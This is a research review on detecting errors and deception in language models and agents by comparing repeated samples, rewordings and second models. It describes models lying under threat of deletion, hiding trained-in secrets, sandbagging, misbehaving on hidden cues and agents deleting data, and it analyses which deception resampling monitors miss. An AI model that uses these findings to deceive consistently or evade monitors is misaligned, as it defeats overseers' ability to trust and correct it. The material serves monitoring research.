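Multiple-choice tests show the same problem on a larger scale. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that were both wrong gave the same answer. For 71 models on the public Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

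Models would be expected to agree more often than random choice predicts, because the wrong options on a test are rarely equally tempting. But models from the same developer also agreed in their errors more often than models from different developers, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, after accounting for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, other features. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face.

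On Helm, the accuracy of two models mattered more to their agreement than whether they shared a developer. The researchers' regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different developers agree about 60% of the time, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. So the most accurate models, which would otherwise make the best checkers, are more likely to make the same errors.

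The finding also matters when a second model grades answers without an answer key. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each developer grade the other models by comparing their answers with its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They often overrated models from the same developer even more.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vote among 15 newer models could overcome such errors. The models answered 305 four-option legal questions at temperature 0. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905.

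The 87% figure is hard to interpret because Manrique and colleagues do not state how many models had to fail for a question to count. If it is the average share of failing models that chose the most common wrong option, chance alone would make it fairly high. That share is always 100% when only one model fails, and it averages 67% when two models choose at random among three wrong options.

Although the vote compared poorly with Gemini, it was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the average of the 15 models, which was about 75%. If the models had erred independently, with the same accuracy on every question, the vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so shared errors lowered its accuracy by about 14 points.

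At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

Some shared errors came from flaws in the questions. Two of the ten hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt did not include. Another had an answer option with contradictory figures, "thirty percent (10%)". Supplying the missing document might change the answers to the first two questions, but adding a sixteenth model probably would not.

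### A lower limit on the error of a vote

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, derive a limit for yes-or-no questions that corresponds to the limit on averaging. In their statistical model, each member has a hidden score

Z = √ρ × U + √(1 − ρ) × ξ

where all members share U, each has its own ξ, and both follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation between two members' scores is ρ. A member errs when its score falls below a threshold τ, chosen to give the right error rate ε. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then τ = Φ⁻¹(ε).

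With a very large number of members, their individual parts ξ average out. More than half of the members err whenever √ρ × U is below τ, so the error rate of the vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

On medical exam questions, the estimated ρ was about 0.7–0.8 for models of the same family and 0.4–0.5 for models of different families. Suppose each model is right 80% of the time. At ρ = 0.75, combining the answers of an unlimited number of models would still give the wrong answer on about 17% of the questions, compared with 20% for one model. At ρ = 0.45, the combined answer would be wrong on about 10%.

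Choosing models from several families raises the possible gain from combining them, but the actual gain was small. Turkmen and colleagues built ensembles by repeatedly adding the model that contributed the most new information about the right answer. Five models chosen this way had an error rate of 16.3% on the medical questions, compared with about 17% for the most accurate single model.

### Why Tan and colleagues found so little overlap

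These percentages describe something different from the figure reported by Tan and colleagues, who found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors recurred consistently in another, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

| Study | Errors counted | Answer format | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | All self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5-14B | Free text | 9.6% |
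| Kim and colleagues (Helm) | Questions that both models of a pair got wrong | Four options | 60% |
| Manrique and colleagues | Questions that models got wrong, counting only those that failed | Four options | 87% |

The first row includes questions that the second model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered correctly. The other two leave out every model that was right. The two kinds of figure are related as follows:

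share of A's errors that B repeats = P(B errs, given that A errs) × P(same answer, given that both err)

Suppose model B also errs on 30% of the questions that model A gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as A on 60% of those. B then repeats 18% of A's errors. Tan and colleagues' stricter standard counts only the errors that recur in every sample from B. If only half of the matching errors do, the figure is 9%, even though the two models agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong.

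The question format also matters, because a four-option question has only three wrong answers, whereas a free-text question allows any number of wrong names or dates. Tan and colleagues' figure comes from only one pair of models, which have different developers and very different sizes. Since Kim and colleagues found more agreement among accurate models, the overlap between two of today's strongest models could be well above 9.6%.

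When a monitor compares two models, the product in the formula is the share of A's errors that the comparison cannot detect. In the example, B would disagree with 82% of A's wrong answers. B would also disagree whenever A was right and B was wrong, so a weak second model would cause many false alarms.

Tan and colleagues probe a second model's internal activity rather than comparing answers, so even weak second models were useful. On self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose from 0.825 to 0.836 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, to 0.845 with a Llama model of the same size, and to 0.879 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

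### Does rewording catch errors that new samples miss?

Rewording the prompt doesn't require a second model. *SAC3* (2023) describes a method that has a language model write several questions equivalent to the original, asks the same model whether they are equivalent, and discards those that aren't. It then checks whether the answers to the remaining questions agree. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) explains that the aim is to catch plausible errors that a model repeats each time it is asked the same version of a question.

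There is good evidence that a prompt's wording can cause an error in all samples at once. Fortuna and Bertalanič changed their prompt partway through the study, so some models answered the same questions under two versions. Samples that shared a version also shared an additional error. In six models, differences between runs accounted for up to 11% of the variance in error, and the researchers attribute these differences to the change of prompt. Drawing more samples under either prompt would not have revealed this additional error. But it is much smaller than the error that a model's samples typically share on a question, most of which would presumably remain after rewording.

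Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared both approaches with the same number of responses. Two methods, SPUQ and Inverse-Entropy, used the original question and four rewordings. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT used five samples of the original. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong answers to 500 trivia questions:

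| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| SPUQ (rewording) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Inverse-Entropy (rewording) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Rewording did best with the two stronger models, possibly because their remaining errors vary less from sample to sample. The methods also score the answers differently, which may explain part of the gap. On questions that require combining several facts, SPUQ and semantic entropy performed about equally well for both Qwen models. On the trivia questions, a single response from GPT-5-mini did better than either method, with an AUROC of 0.83, when the prompt asked for several candidate answers with probabilities that add up to 1.

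*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to seven rewordings of mathematics problems with seven new samples from the original wording. The rewordings included reordered premises, a dialogue and a Chinese translation. Disagreement among answers to the rewordings was slightly better at predicting how many other models would fail on a problem. Its average rank correlation with that number was 0.56 on one problem set and 0.53 on the other, compared with 0.51 on both for semantic entropy.

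This measures difficulty rather than the model's own error. Both kinds of disagreement also rose with difficulty among problems the model had solved correctly, so many of those cases would be false alarms for an error monitor.

In one of their examples, Qwen3-8B was asked for (x + 2)² when √(x + 2) = 2. It chose a wrong option for the original wording but the right one for all seven rewordings. The disagreement score was zero because it compares only the answers to the rewordings with one another. A monitor would have caught the error only by comparing those answers with the original one.

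In another example, the original answer was right, but only two of the seven rewordings led to the same answer. Three led to the same wrong option, and two produced no readable answer. Rewording can create errors as well as reveal them, so a monitor needs to be tested on correctly answered questions to measure how often this happens.

Changing the context has had mixed results. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each member of a five-model team a different estimation method, such as comparing the quantity with a known one or setting upper and lower bounds. The team's error fell by 4.6%, but the drop was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of experiments. When the models only listed factors for a calculator to multiply, the error rose, and it rose further when the prompt also supplied a list of reference values.

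For models that control robots, *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports a more consistent benefit from rewording. Combining the model's confidence across several phrasings of an instruction improved calibration in all three sets of tasks, and using more phrasings generally improved it further.

Rewording therefore probably catches some errors that new samples miss, but none of these experiments measures how many. A direct test would start with errors that recur in, say, 15 samples of the original prompt, and count how many change after rewording. It would also need to count how often rewording changes answers that were consistently right.

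## Experiments on deception

A model may deceive for a reason that stays the same in every run, such as a threat in the prompt or a goal acquired in training, so the deceptive answer may persist across new samples and rewordings.

### What counts as deception

Researchers separate deception from error in different ways. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) uses a common definition of lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) classifies a response as deceptive if it systematically misleads to serve an aim other than informing the user. *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) also examines the reasoning chain, which must acknowledge the truth and explain why departing from it serves the goal.

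It is hard to verify what a model believes. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue, may have come to believe that it is green, or may have learned only a reflex. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or keep secrets, and found limited evidence that these models believed the opposite of what they said. Some published tests of lie detectors may therefore have measured how well the detectors identify trained-in errors rather than lies.

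### Dilemmas in which honesty costs money

The most direct evidence on whether deceptive answers vary between samples comes from *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), which gave language models dilemmas with one honest and one deceptive option. Some dilemmas came from DoubleBind, a set written for the study. In one of these, a manager praises an employee for a teammate's analysis. The employee can credit the teammate or accept the praise, and being honest means losing a raise of $1,000 to $100,000, depending on the version. Other dilemmas came from an existing set, DailyDilemmas, to which the study added rising costs for honesty. In one of these, a video game player can report a bug or exploit it to win prize money.

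The experiments used Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, two Qwen3 models, Olmo 3 7B and Gemini 3 Flash. The models chose between honesty and deception either immediately or after writing a reasoning chain. Without reasoning, they favored honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty had worse consequences. Reasoning made them more honest, and longer chains generally increased honesty more, except in Gemini 3 Flash.

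The researchers then tested how easily the recommendations changed, in three ways:

- Resampling: they drew five chains per dilemma at temperature 1 and checked how often the other four led to a different recommendation from the first.
- Rewording: they changed the wording, the punctuation and the order of the options.
- Internal noise: they added small random numbers to the model's internal activity at every token of the chain.

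Under all three disturbances, deceptive recommendations flipped to honest ones far more often than the reverse. Yuan and colleagues chart the flip rates without stating the values, but they describe the rate under rewording as very low for honest answers and substantial for deceptive ones. They conclude that deception is "metastable", meaning that small disturbances easily tip it into honesty. This fits less well with the finding that a single dose of noise had no significant effect in most cases when the models had to answer at once. The researchers suspect that noise has to accumulate over a chain.

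### The base-rate objection

If a model had an 80% chance of answering each dilemma honestly, resampling would flip 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones. Deception would look four times as fragile, even though the chance of an honest answer would not depend on the previous answer.

The objection holds even if the dilemmas differ. Samples from the same prompt are exchangeable, so a deceptive answer followed by an honest one is exactly as likely as the reverse. Let X be the probability of either sequence over all dilemmas, and m the overall share of honest answers. Then

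flip rate of deceptive answers = X / (1 − m)

flip rate of honest answers = X / m

and the ratio of the two rates is m / (1 − m). It is 4 if 80% of the answers are honest and 9 if 90% are. The asymmetry under resampling therefore follows from honesty being more common, and is not evidence that deception is fragile.

The size of the flip rates is more informative because it shows how often a model gives mixed answers to the same dilemma. In each row below, 80% of all answers are honest.

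| Dilemmas | Deceptive answers that flip | Honest answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| All have an 80% chance of honesty | 80% | 20% |
| Half always honest, half with a 60% chance | 60% | 15% |
| 70% always honest, 20% evenly split, 10% always deceptive | 25% | 6% |
| 80% always honest, 20% always deceptive | 0% | 0% |

A large share of the deceptive answers flipped, which rules out anything like the last row. In many of the dilemmas where these models recommended deception, they did so only some of the time.

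A similar objection applies to rewording if the original wording is just one of several equivalent ones. Noise is different because the researchers compared noisy runs with noiseless ones, so flips from deceptive to honest answers need not balance flips in the other direction. If noise destabilizes deception in particular, the overall share of honest answers should rise, which would be better evidence than the flip rates.

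Two other tests in the paper partly address the objection. In one, Yuan and colleagues recorded the model's internal state just before the final choice in two chains that recommended the same kind of option. They then moved from one state to the other in small steps and checked whether the model still chose that kind of option at each step. They used equal numbers of honest and deceptive pairs, so the greater frequency of honest answers can't explain a difference between the two.

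| Model | Honest pairs that kept their answer | Deceptive pairs that kept their answer |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% |

Deception was clearly less stable in two of the four models. In the other two, a gap appeared only after the researchers added a lot of noise, and for Qwen it was small enough to be due to chance (90% against 85%). The test also does not rule out that deceptive answers came more often from dilemmas in which the model was nearly undecided.

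The other test followed single reasoning chains by Gemma 3 4B. The researchers made the model answer after every sentence and measured how long it stayed with each option. They used only chains in which the model ended with a different choice from its initial one, half changing from honest to deceptive and half the reverse. The model stayed with the deceptive option for shorter stretches than the honest one, even in chains that ended in deception.

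Balancing the chains doesn't fully remove the effect of the base rate of honesty. If each sentence independently had an 80% chance of leaving the model on the honest side, honest stretches would last five sentences on average and deceptive ones 1.25. The model would then also have stayed with honesty longer than with deception before abandoning it, but the researchers found no significant difference. A uniform lean towards honesty therefore doesn't fully explain the results, and deception is probably somewhat fragile in some models.

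### Frequent flips do not make a good monitor

Even if deceptive answers often flip when resampled, disagreement may not reliably identify deception. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 dilemmas honestly, 200 of its first answers will be deceptive on average. Of these, 160 flip when the monitor draws a second sample, but so do 160 of the 800 honest answers. The monitor catches 80% of the deceptive answers, but half of its 320 alarms are for honest ones. This split is even for any mix of dilemmas because the two samples are exchangeable, so an honest answer followed by a deceptive one is as likely as the reverse.

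More samples help if the monitor flags only answers that differ from the majority. This works when the model is mostly honest. If it deceives in four runs out of five, the monitor flags the honest answer and misses the deceptive ones.

Drawing more samples cannot expose deception in dilemmas where the model always deceives, because the samples never disagree. These dilemmas account for half of all deceptive answers in the third row of the table of flip rates. The test is also unusually favorable to a monitor because every dilemma has only two options, one of them deceptive, so any disagreement means that at least one sample recommended deception. Ordinary requests have many different honest answers, so samples can disagree without any of them being deceptive.

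The study's main limitation is that it measured recommendations, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge do not capture what a model would do under stress. A model that recommends accepting undeserved praise hides nothing from the person it advises, and a model that lies to an overseer about its own conduct might behave quite differently.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests something closer to actual lying. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not that belief is accurate. One of its measures runs the same pressure prompt ten times and classifies the model as lying if it lies in any run. All the models tested did significantly worse on this measure than on a single run. Some lies under pressure must therefore appear in only some runs, because if every lie recurred in every run, ten runs would have given the same result as one. The measure does not show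 how many of the lies recurred all ten times.

### Reading chains compared with resampling them

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether another model could foresee deception by reading the chain. They took chains by Gemma 3 27B, half of which ended in a deceptive recommendation, cut each one off before the decision appeared, and had Gemini 3 Flash predict the ending. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest endings but only about 53% of the deceptive ones. Many chains read like balanced lists of pros and cons, and the decision to deceive could be surprising even after nearly 1,000 words.

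The 53% detection rate would be useful in a monitor, although the researchers describe it as no better than chance, because Gemini wrongly predicted deception in only about 3% of the honest chains. If a fifth of all chains ended in deception, about 82% of the monitor's alarms would be correct, but it would miss nearly half of the deceptive cases. In a less strict test, the reader saw the first 1,000 words of each chain, which sometimes revealed the decision. For three models, it then correctly predicted 70% to 81% of deceptive endings and 93% to 99% of honest ones.

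Whether resampling would detect deception better than reading the chain depends on how deception is spread across dilemmas. If the model had an 80% chance of answering honestly on every dilemma, one extra sample would catch 80% of deceptive answers but also flag 20% of honest ones. If it always deceived on some dilemmas and never on others, resampling would catch no deceptive answers, though a reader might still notice something in the chain. The study doesn't score the two methods as monitors on the same answers. They could complement each other, since a chain that looks balanced to a reader may still disagree with four others on the same dilemma.

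In a test of more deliberate concealment, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female. The models mentioned the secret in their chains but denied it in their answers. GPT-5.5 Pro, reading both chains and answers, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors based on internal activity or token probabilities scored between 0.50 and 0.65, although they had scored at least 0.81 when prompts told models to lie. The comparison favors GPT-5.5 Pro, because the researchers had discarded training examples whose chains did not clearly show the hidden belief.

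*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found signs of deliberate underperformance in the chains. All 2,419 answers in which GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B deliberately underperformed had some sign of it in the written reasoning. Neither result shows that a reader could detect the intentions of a model that had learned in training to keep them out of the chain.

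Another method that needs only one run is to ask the model how likely its own answer is to be true. Asad and colleagues tested this on deception that arose under conflicting incentives, without any request for a false answer. Low stated probabilities distinguished deceptive responses from others with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM-4.7-Flash.

### Deception with a constant cause

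Resampling should work worst when every run has the same reason to deceive. Wang, Zhang and Sun created such a case by telling a reasoning model that it would be deleted if it ever revealed the truth and would stay in operation if it lied, then asking it yes-or-no questions about simple facts. Every new sample is drawn under the same threat, so the samples may all contain the same lie. They detected the lies from the model's internal activity with 89% accuracy, and this method doesn't require the lies to vary between samples.

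The models that Cooney and colleagues trained lie because of their weights, which are the same in every sample. The researchers left out one variant because it did not lie consistently enough. Asking such a model ten times whether it knows the user's gender should usually produce ten denials, but a different task can reveal the hidden belief. When a user asked for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", a model trained to believe that the user was female used the feminine form of the verb. On a range of such tasks, the models built on Qwen3.6 27B acted on their hidden belief 78% of the time.

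Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the message contained an irrelevant cue, such as a female name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be true. For one of them, neither stated belief nor token probabilities distinguished false answers from true ones better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56. The tokens of the false answers were about as probable as those of the true ones, so resampling would probably not have shown much more disagreement on the false answers. These models may believe the false answers, in which case they are making self-consistent errors rather than lying.

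Models differ greatly in how often they keep up a deception when questioned further. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks* (2025), researchers instructed models to deceive and then asked a follow-up question. OpenAI's o1 deceived on 383 of 543 questions it could normally answer, and kept up the deception in 91% of the follow-ups. Gemini 1.5 Pro deceived on 544 of 580 questions but kept it up in only 7% of the follow-ups. Follow-up questions would thus have exposed most of Gemini's lies but few of o1's.

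*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes an older detector that asks a model unrelated questions after a suspected lie and looks for a pattern in the answers that indicates lying. Its score closely tracked the chance that the model would lie again (correlations of 0.84 to 0.96), so it could miss a lie that the model would not repeat. Resampling can instead miss a lie that the model repeats consistently. The older detector did no better than guessing on the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie.

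More capable models may also be more consistent. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) tested for deception on harmless prompts that gave no instruction to lie. Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini answered nearly all rewordings of a question the same way, while weaker models such as Llama 3.1 split more evenly between answers. If a strong model deceives on such a question, comparing its answers to different rewordings will rarely reveal it.

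### Misconduct that needs a cue

Some models misbehave only when the prompt resembles part of their training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked the model general questions, with and without a reference to the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each at temperature 1. Misaligned answers in this line of research include harmful advice as well as lies, so the results are only indirect evidence about deception. The last column below gives the chance that ten samples contain at least one misaligned answer.

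| Question | Misaligned answers without the cue | With the cue | Chance of seeing one in ten samples with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom on a road trip or fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% | 60% |
| Making quick money, in general or at sea | 0% | 4.3% | 36% |
| Historical guests for a dinner or seafood dinner | 0% | 1.4% | 13% |

A hundred samples taken without the cue showed no misconduct. The misconduct occurred only occasionally when the cue was present, so ten samples had a moderate chance of including an instance of it.

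A cue can also make the behavior almost constant. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The models gave their name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time when the prompt included that instruction, but seven of ten did so in at most 1% of their answers without it. Repeated samples would mostly agree with or without the instruction, so only comparing answers to the two prompts would reveal the change.

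Testers therefore have to find the right cue, which can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data with examples of insecure code. GPT-4o models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the 90% mixture, the rate rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

### Pretending to be less capable

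One method does score a model's agreement with itself as a sign of deception, but it varies the wording of the question, not only the random draw. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues introduced it in *Same Question, Different Lies* (2026) to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They argue that a model without the ability shows the same confusion across all wordings, while a capable model has to choose how to appear weak and chooses inconsistently. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) calls this the strongest current detector that needs no access to a model's internals, and proposes it as the next target for attacks that adapt to the detector.

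The argument is nearly the reverse of the one behind semantic entropy, in which answers vary because the model lacks knowledge. Both effects may be real. If so, a detector cannot use disagreement alone to distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that is pretending not to, and it needs some further difference between the two patterns.

Deception doesn't always make a model's answers more varied. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), a small model told to underperform on multiple-choice questions chose option E for 32% of its answers and option F for 26%, so its answers became less spread out. The study measured this across questions, not across samples of one question, but a model that picks by position might also repeat the same letter in every sample. Shuffling the options between samples would expose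 this, because the same letter would then stand for different answers.

Tests of such detectors need honest answers from the same model for comparison. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin and colleagues found that a detector based on text embeddings caught 89% of sandbagging when the test mixed several models, but only 2% when all the answers came from one model. The detector had learned to recognize which model wrote each answer. They also found that a model acting as monitor tended to treat wrong answers as suspicious. A disagreement monitor could likewise score well only because the deceptive answers in the test happen to concern harder questions.

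No published study appears to have tested semantic entropy, or agreement among repeated samples of one prompt, on deliberate lies. The flip rates of Yuan and colleagues are the closest substitute. A proper test would need many lies that contradict the model's verified beliefs, honest answers from the same model to equally hard questions, and a separate count of the lies that recur in every sample.

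### Which deception resampling could reveal

For most kinds of deception, another comparison is more promising than drawing new samples of the same prompt.

| Kind of deception | Likely result of ten samples | More promising comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional lies by a mostly honest model | A few deviating answers | More samples of the same prompt |
| Lies in most runs | Disagreement, with honest answers in the minority | An outside check of the disputed claim |
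| Lies caused by a constant threat or instruction | Agreement | The same question without the pressure |
| A secret acquired in training | Agreement | A task that requires the hidden knowledge |
| Deception that depends on a cue | Agreement if the cue is missing | Varied prompts that resemble training data or real use |

Researchers can also use repeated samples to establish what a model believes. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, explains that the organizers questioned each model several times without pressuring it to lie. If the answers agreed, the organizers treated them as the model's belief and labeled later statements that contradicted it as lies. This method fails if the model has the same reason to lie when the pressure is removed.

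EleutherAI also warns that such tests work best for concrete false claims and largely miss deception by omission or distorted reporting, which may matter more as models take on longer tasks. If a model omits a failed test from its report in every run, the reports will agree. If it mentions the failure in only some runs, semantic entropy should register a difference, because a report without the failure does not entail one that includes it. But it would also register a difference between two honest summaries of different lengths.

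## Unsafe actions and failures in repeated agent runs

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps. At each step it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for example to search a mailbox for invoices. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Repeated runs of an agent give a monitor much more to compare than repeated answers do, but many of the differences between runs are harmless.

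### When two runs count as different

Runs can differ in which tools the agent calls, in the details it passes to them, and in its closing message. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured all three. The similarity of two tool sequences is

1 − (changes needed to turn one sequence into the other) / (length of the longer one)

where a change adds, removes or replaces one tool. If one run searches, reads and sends, and another only searches and sends, their similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. For the details, Yagubyan counted how many of the values that appeared in either run at a given step appeared in both.

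Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times. The simulated tools always gave the same response to the same request, so all differences came from the models. Average similarity was 0.87 for the tool sequences and 0.69 for the details, but fewer than 5% of the closing messages matched exactly. A monitor that compared the exact wording of those messages would raise an alarm almost every time.

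Only differences in the tool sequence predicted failure. When a model's sequences on a task had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when similarity was lower. Agreement on details had no significant relation to correctness, probably because most of the variation was in things like date formats and search terms. The link between similar sequences and correctness is partly due to the scoring, because a run counted as correct only if it called every required tool. Vague requests also made the sequences less consistent (0.79, against 0.89 for clear ones), so the type of task may explain some of the difference in correctness.

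Despite the second result, a safety monitor needs to consider details. For an agent with access to real files, the file name may be the only difference between deleting a temporary file and deleting a backup.

### Resampling an action before it takes effect

A tool call is only text until the software executes it, so the software can hold back a call, have the model choose its next step nine more times from the same context, and compare all ten choices before executing any. This partly solves a problem that Hägele and colleagues raise about combining repeated attempts, which is that an agent usually can't undo its actions.

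Looking further ahead is harder because someone has to supply the tools' responses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which investigates Claude models that broke into real companies' systems during security tests, uses another Claude model to invent these responses and warns that they may lead to unrepresentative behavior. Full reruns avoid invented responses but need a fresh copy of the environment each time. If the first run changes a shared database, the second starts from a different situation and is not an independent sample.

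The point from which a monitor resamples also matters. Suppose an agent decides at step 3 whether to use a shortcut, and the shortcut always leads it to delete a customer's data at step 10. If it takes the shortcut half the time, complete reruns split evenly. But once it has taken the shortcut, every sample drawn at step 9 leads to the deletion. In general,

variance over complete runs = average variance after the branching point + variance between the average outcomes of different branching points

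and a monitor that resamples from a single point can detect only variation of the first kind.

An agent's recent actions can also make its next action more uniform across samples. Anthropic resampled Claude Mythos 5 just before harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the listed systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of samples when the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its turns came in between. Without a reminder, it never stopped. A monitor that resamples late in a run may therefore find that samples agree because of the earlier misconduct.

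### Does inconsistency predict failure?

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) is the largest test of agents' consistency covered here, with 8,000 runs. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times. Each question required combining facts from several documents, and the agents could search, open a document or give a final answer. Mehta counted the different action sequences each model used on a question.

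| Model | Right on all questions | Right with at most 2 sequences | Right with at least 4 | AUROC for wrong majority answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 87% | 41% | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 82% | 65% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 80% | 86% | 53% | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82% | 86% | 60% | 0.62 |

The last column gives the best of several consistency measures for each model, so it somewhat overstates how well consistency performs. Still, on a subset of 100 questions, consistency did clearly better than stated confidence for all three models compared (0.65–0.74 against 0.48–0.55).

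Hard questions cause both inconsistency and errors, which explains much of the relationship between them. After Mehta accounted for difficulty, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and practically zero for Claude. Claude was the most accurate model, and 61% of its wrong majority answers came on questions where it used at most two sequences, compared with 25% for Llama. As with self-consistent errors on question sets, the monitor was least useful for the model with the fewest failures.

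Mehta also tested accepting an answer only when three runs agreed. For Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, this raised accuracy to 87–88% but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini, accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, even though its action sequences gave better warning than any other model's. Gemini evidently often reached the same wrong answer through different actions, so a monitor that compared only its answers would have missed most of the available information.

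Yagubyan recommends comparing only the first few steps, which saves computation, because 60% of the divergences in that study began within the first two. But in Mehta's data, agreement at the second step predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60, so runs may not go wrong at the point where they separate.

In the same study, Gemini at first produced identical action sequences in over 99% of its runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the service ignored that setting until Mehta changed a second one. This technical problem could easily mislead a monitor by making Gemini look almost perfectly consistent.

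### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

If agents' failures become more random as tasks get longer, disagreement should become a better warning. Hägele and colleagues provide the main evidence that failures do become more random. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, and drew at least 30 samples per question or task.

| Task | How they obtained the samples | What they compared |
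|---|---|---|
| GPQA and MMLU (science and general knowledge) | 3 samples for each of 10 sets of example questions | Answers, or probabilities for the options |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | 30 complete runs | Which of the project's tests passed |
| Safety questions with answer options | 30 samples | Answers against the safe option |
| Safety questions without options | 30 samples | Embeddings of the answers, for variance only |

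The safety questions cover topics such as whether a model would accept being switched off or having its goals changed. On GPQA and MMLU, the example questions in the prompt also varied, so the variance there includes sensitivity to the prompt. A monitor that repeats one exact prompt would measure less variance.

For multiple-choice questions, the main analysis measures error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

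expected error = KL(truth, average answer) + average of KL(average answer, single sample)

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. The average here is a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Two other error measures gave similar results.

The software tests are simpler. If a model's repairs pass a test with probability p, then

expected error = 1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

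where (1 − p)² is squared bias and p(1 − p) is variance. Error-incoherence, the variance divided by the total, is therefore p. A test that passes in 24 of 30 runs has an error-incoherence of 80%, and one that passes in 3 of 30 has 10%. For a whole set of questions, the researchers add up the variances and divide by the sum of the errors.

They sorted the questions by the models' average reasoning length, and the software tasks by the number of actions the models took. Error-incoherence rose with length for all models on GPQA and SWE-bench, and on the safety questions for which they show results. Harder questions also tend to get longer reasoning, so they compared samples within each question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer samples had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same. Differences between questions therefore can't fully explain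 the result, but this doesn't prove that length is the cause, since a model may reason longer in the runs where it is confused.

Instructing models to use more reasoning slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging the answers from several samples reduced it more. With 320 o4-mini samples per GPQA question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while bias stayed the same.

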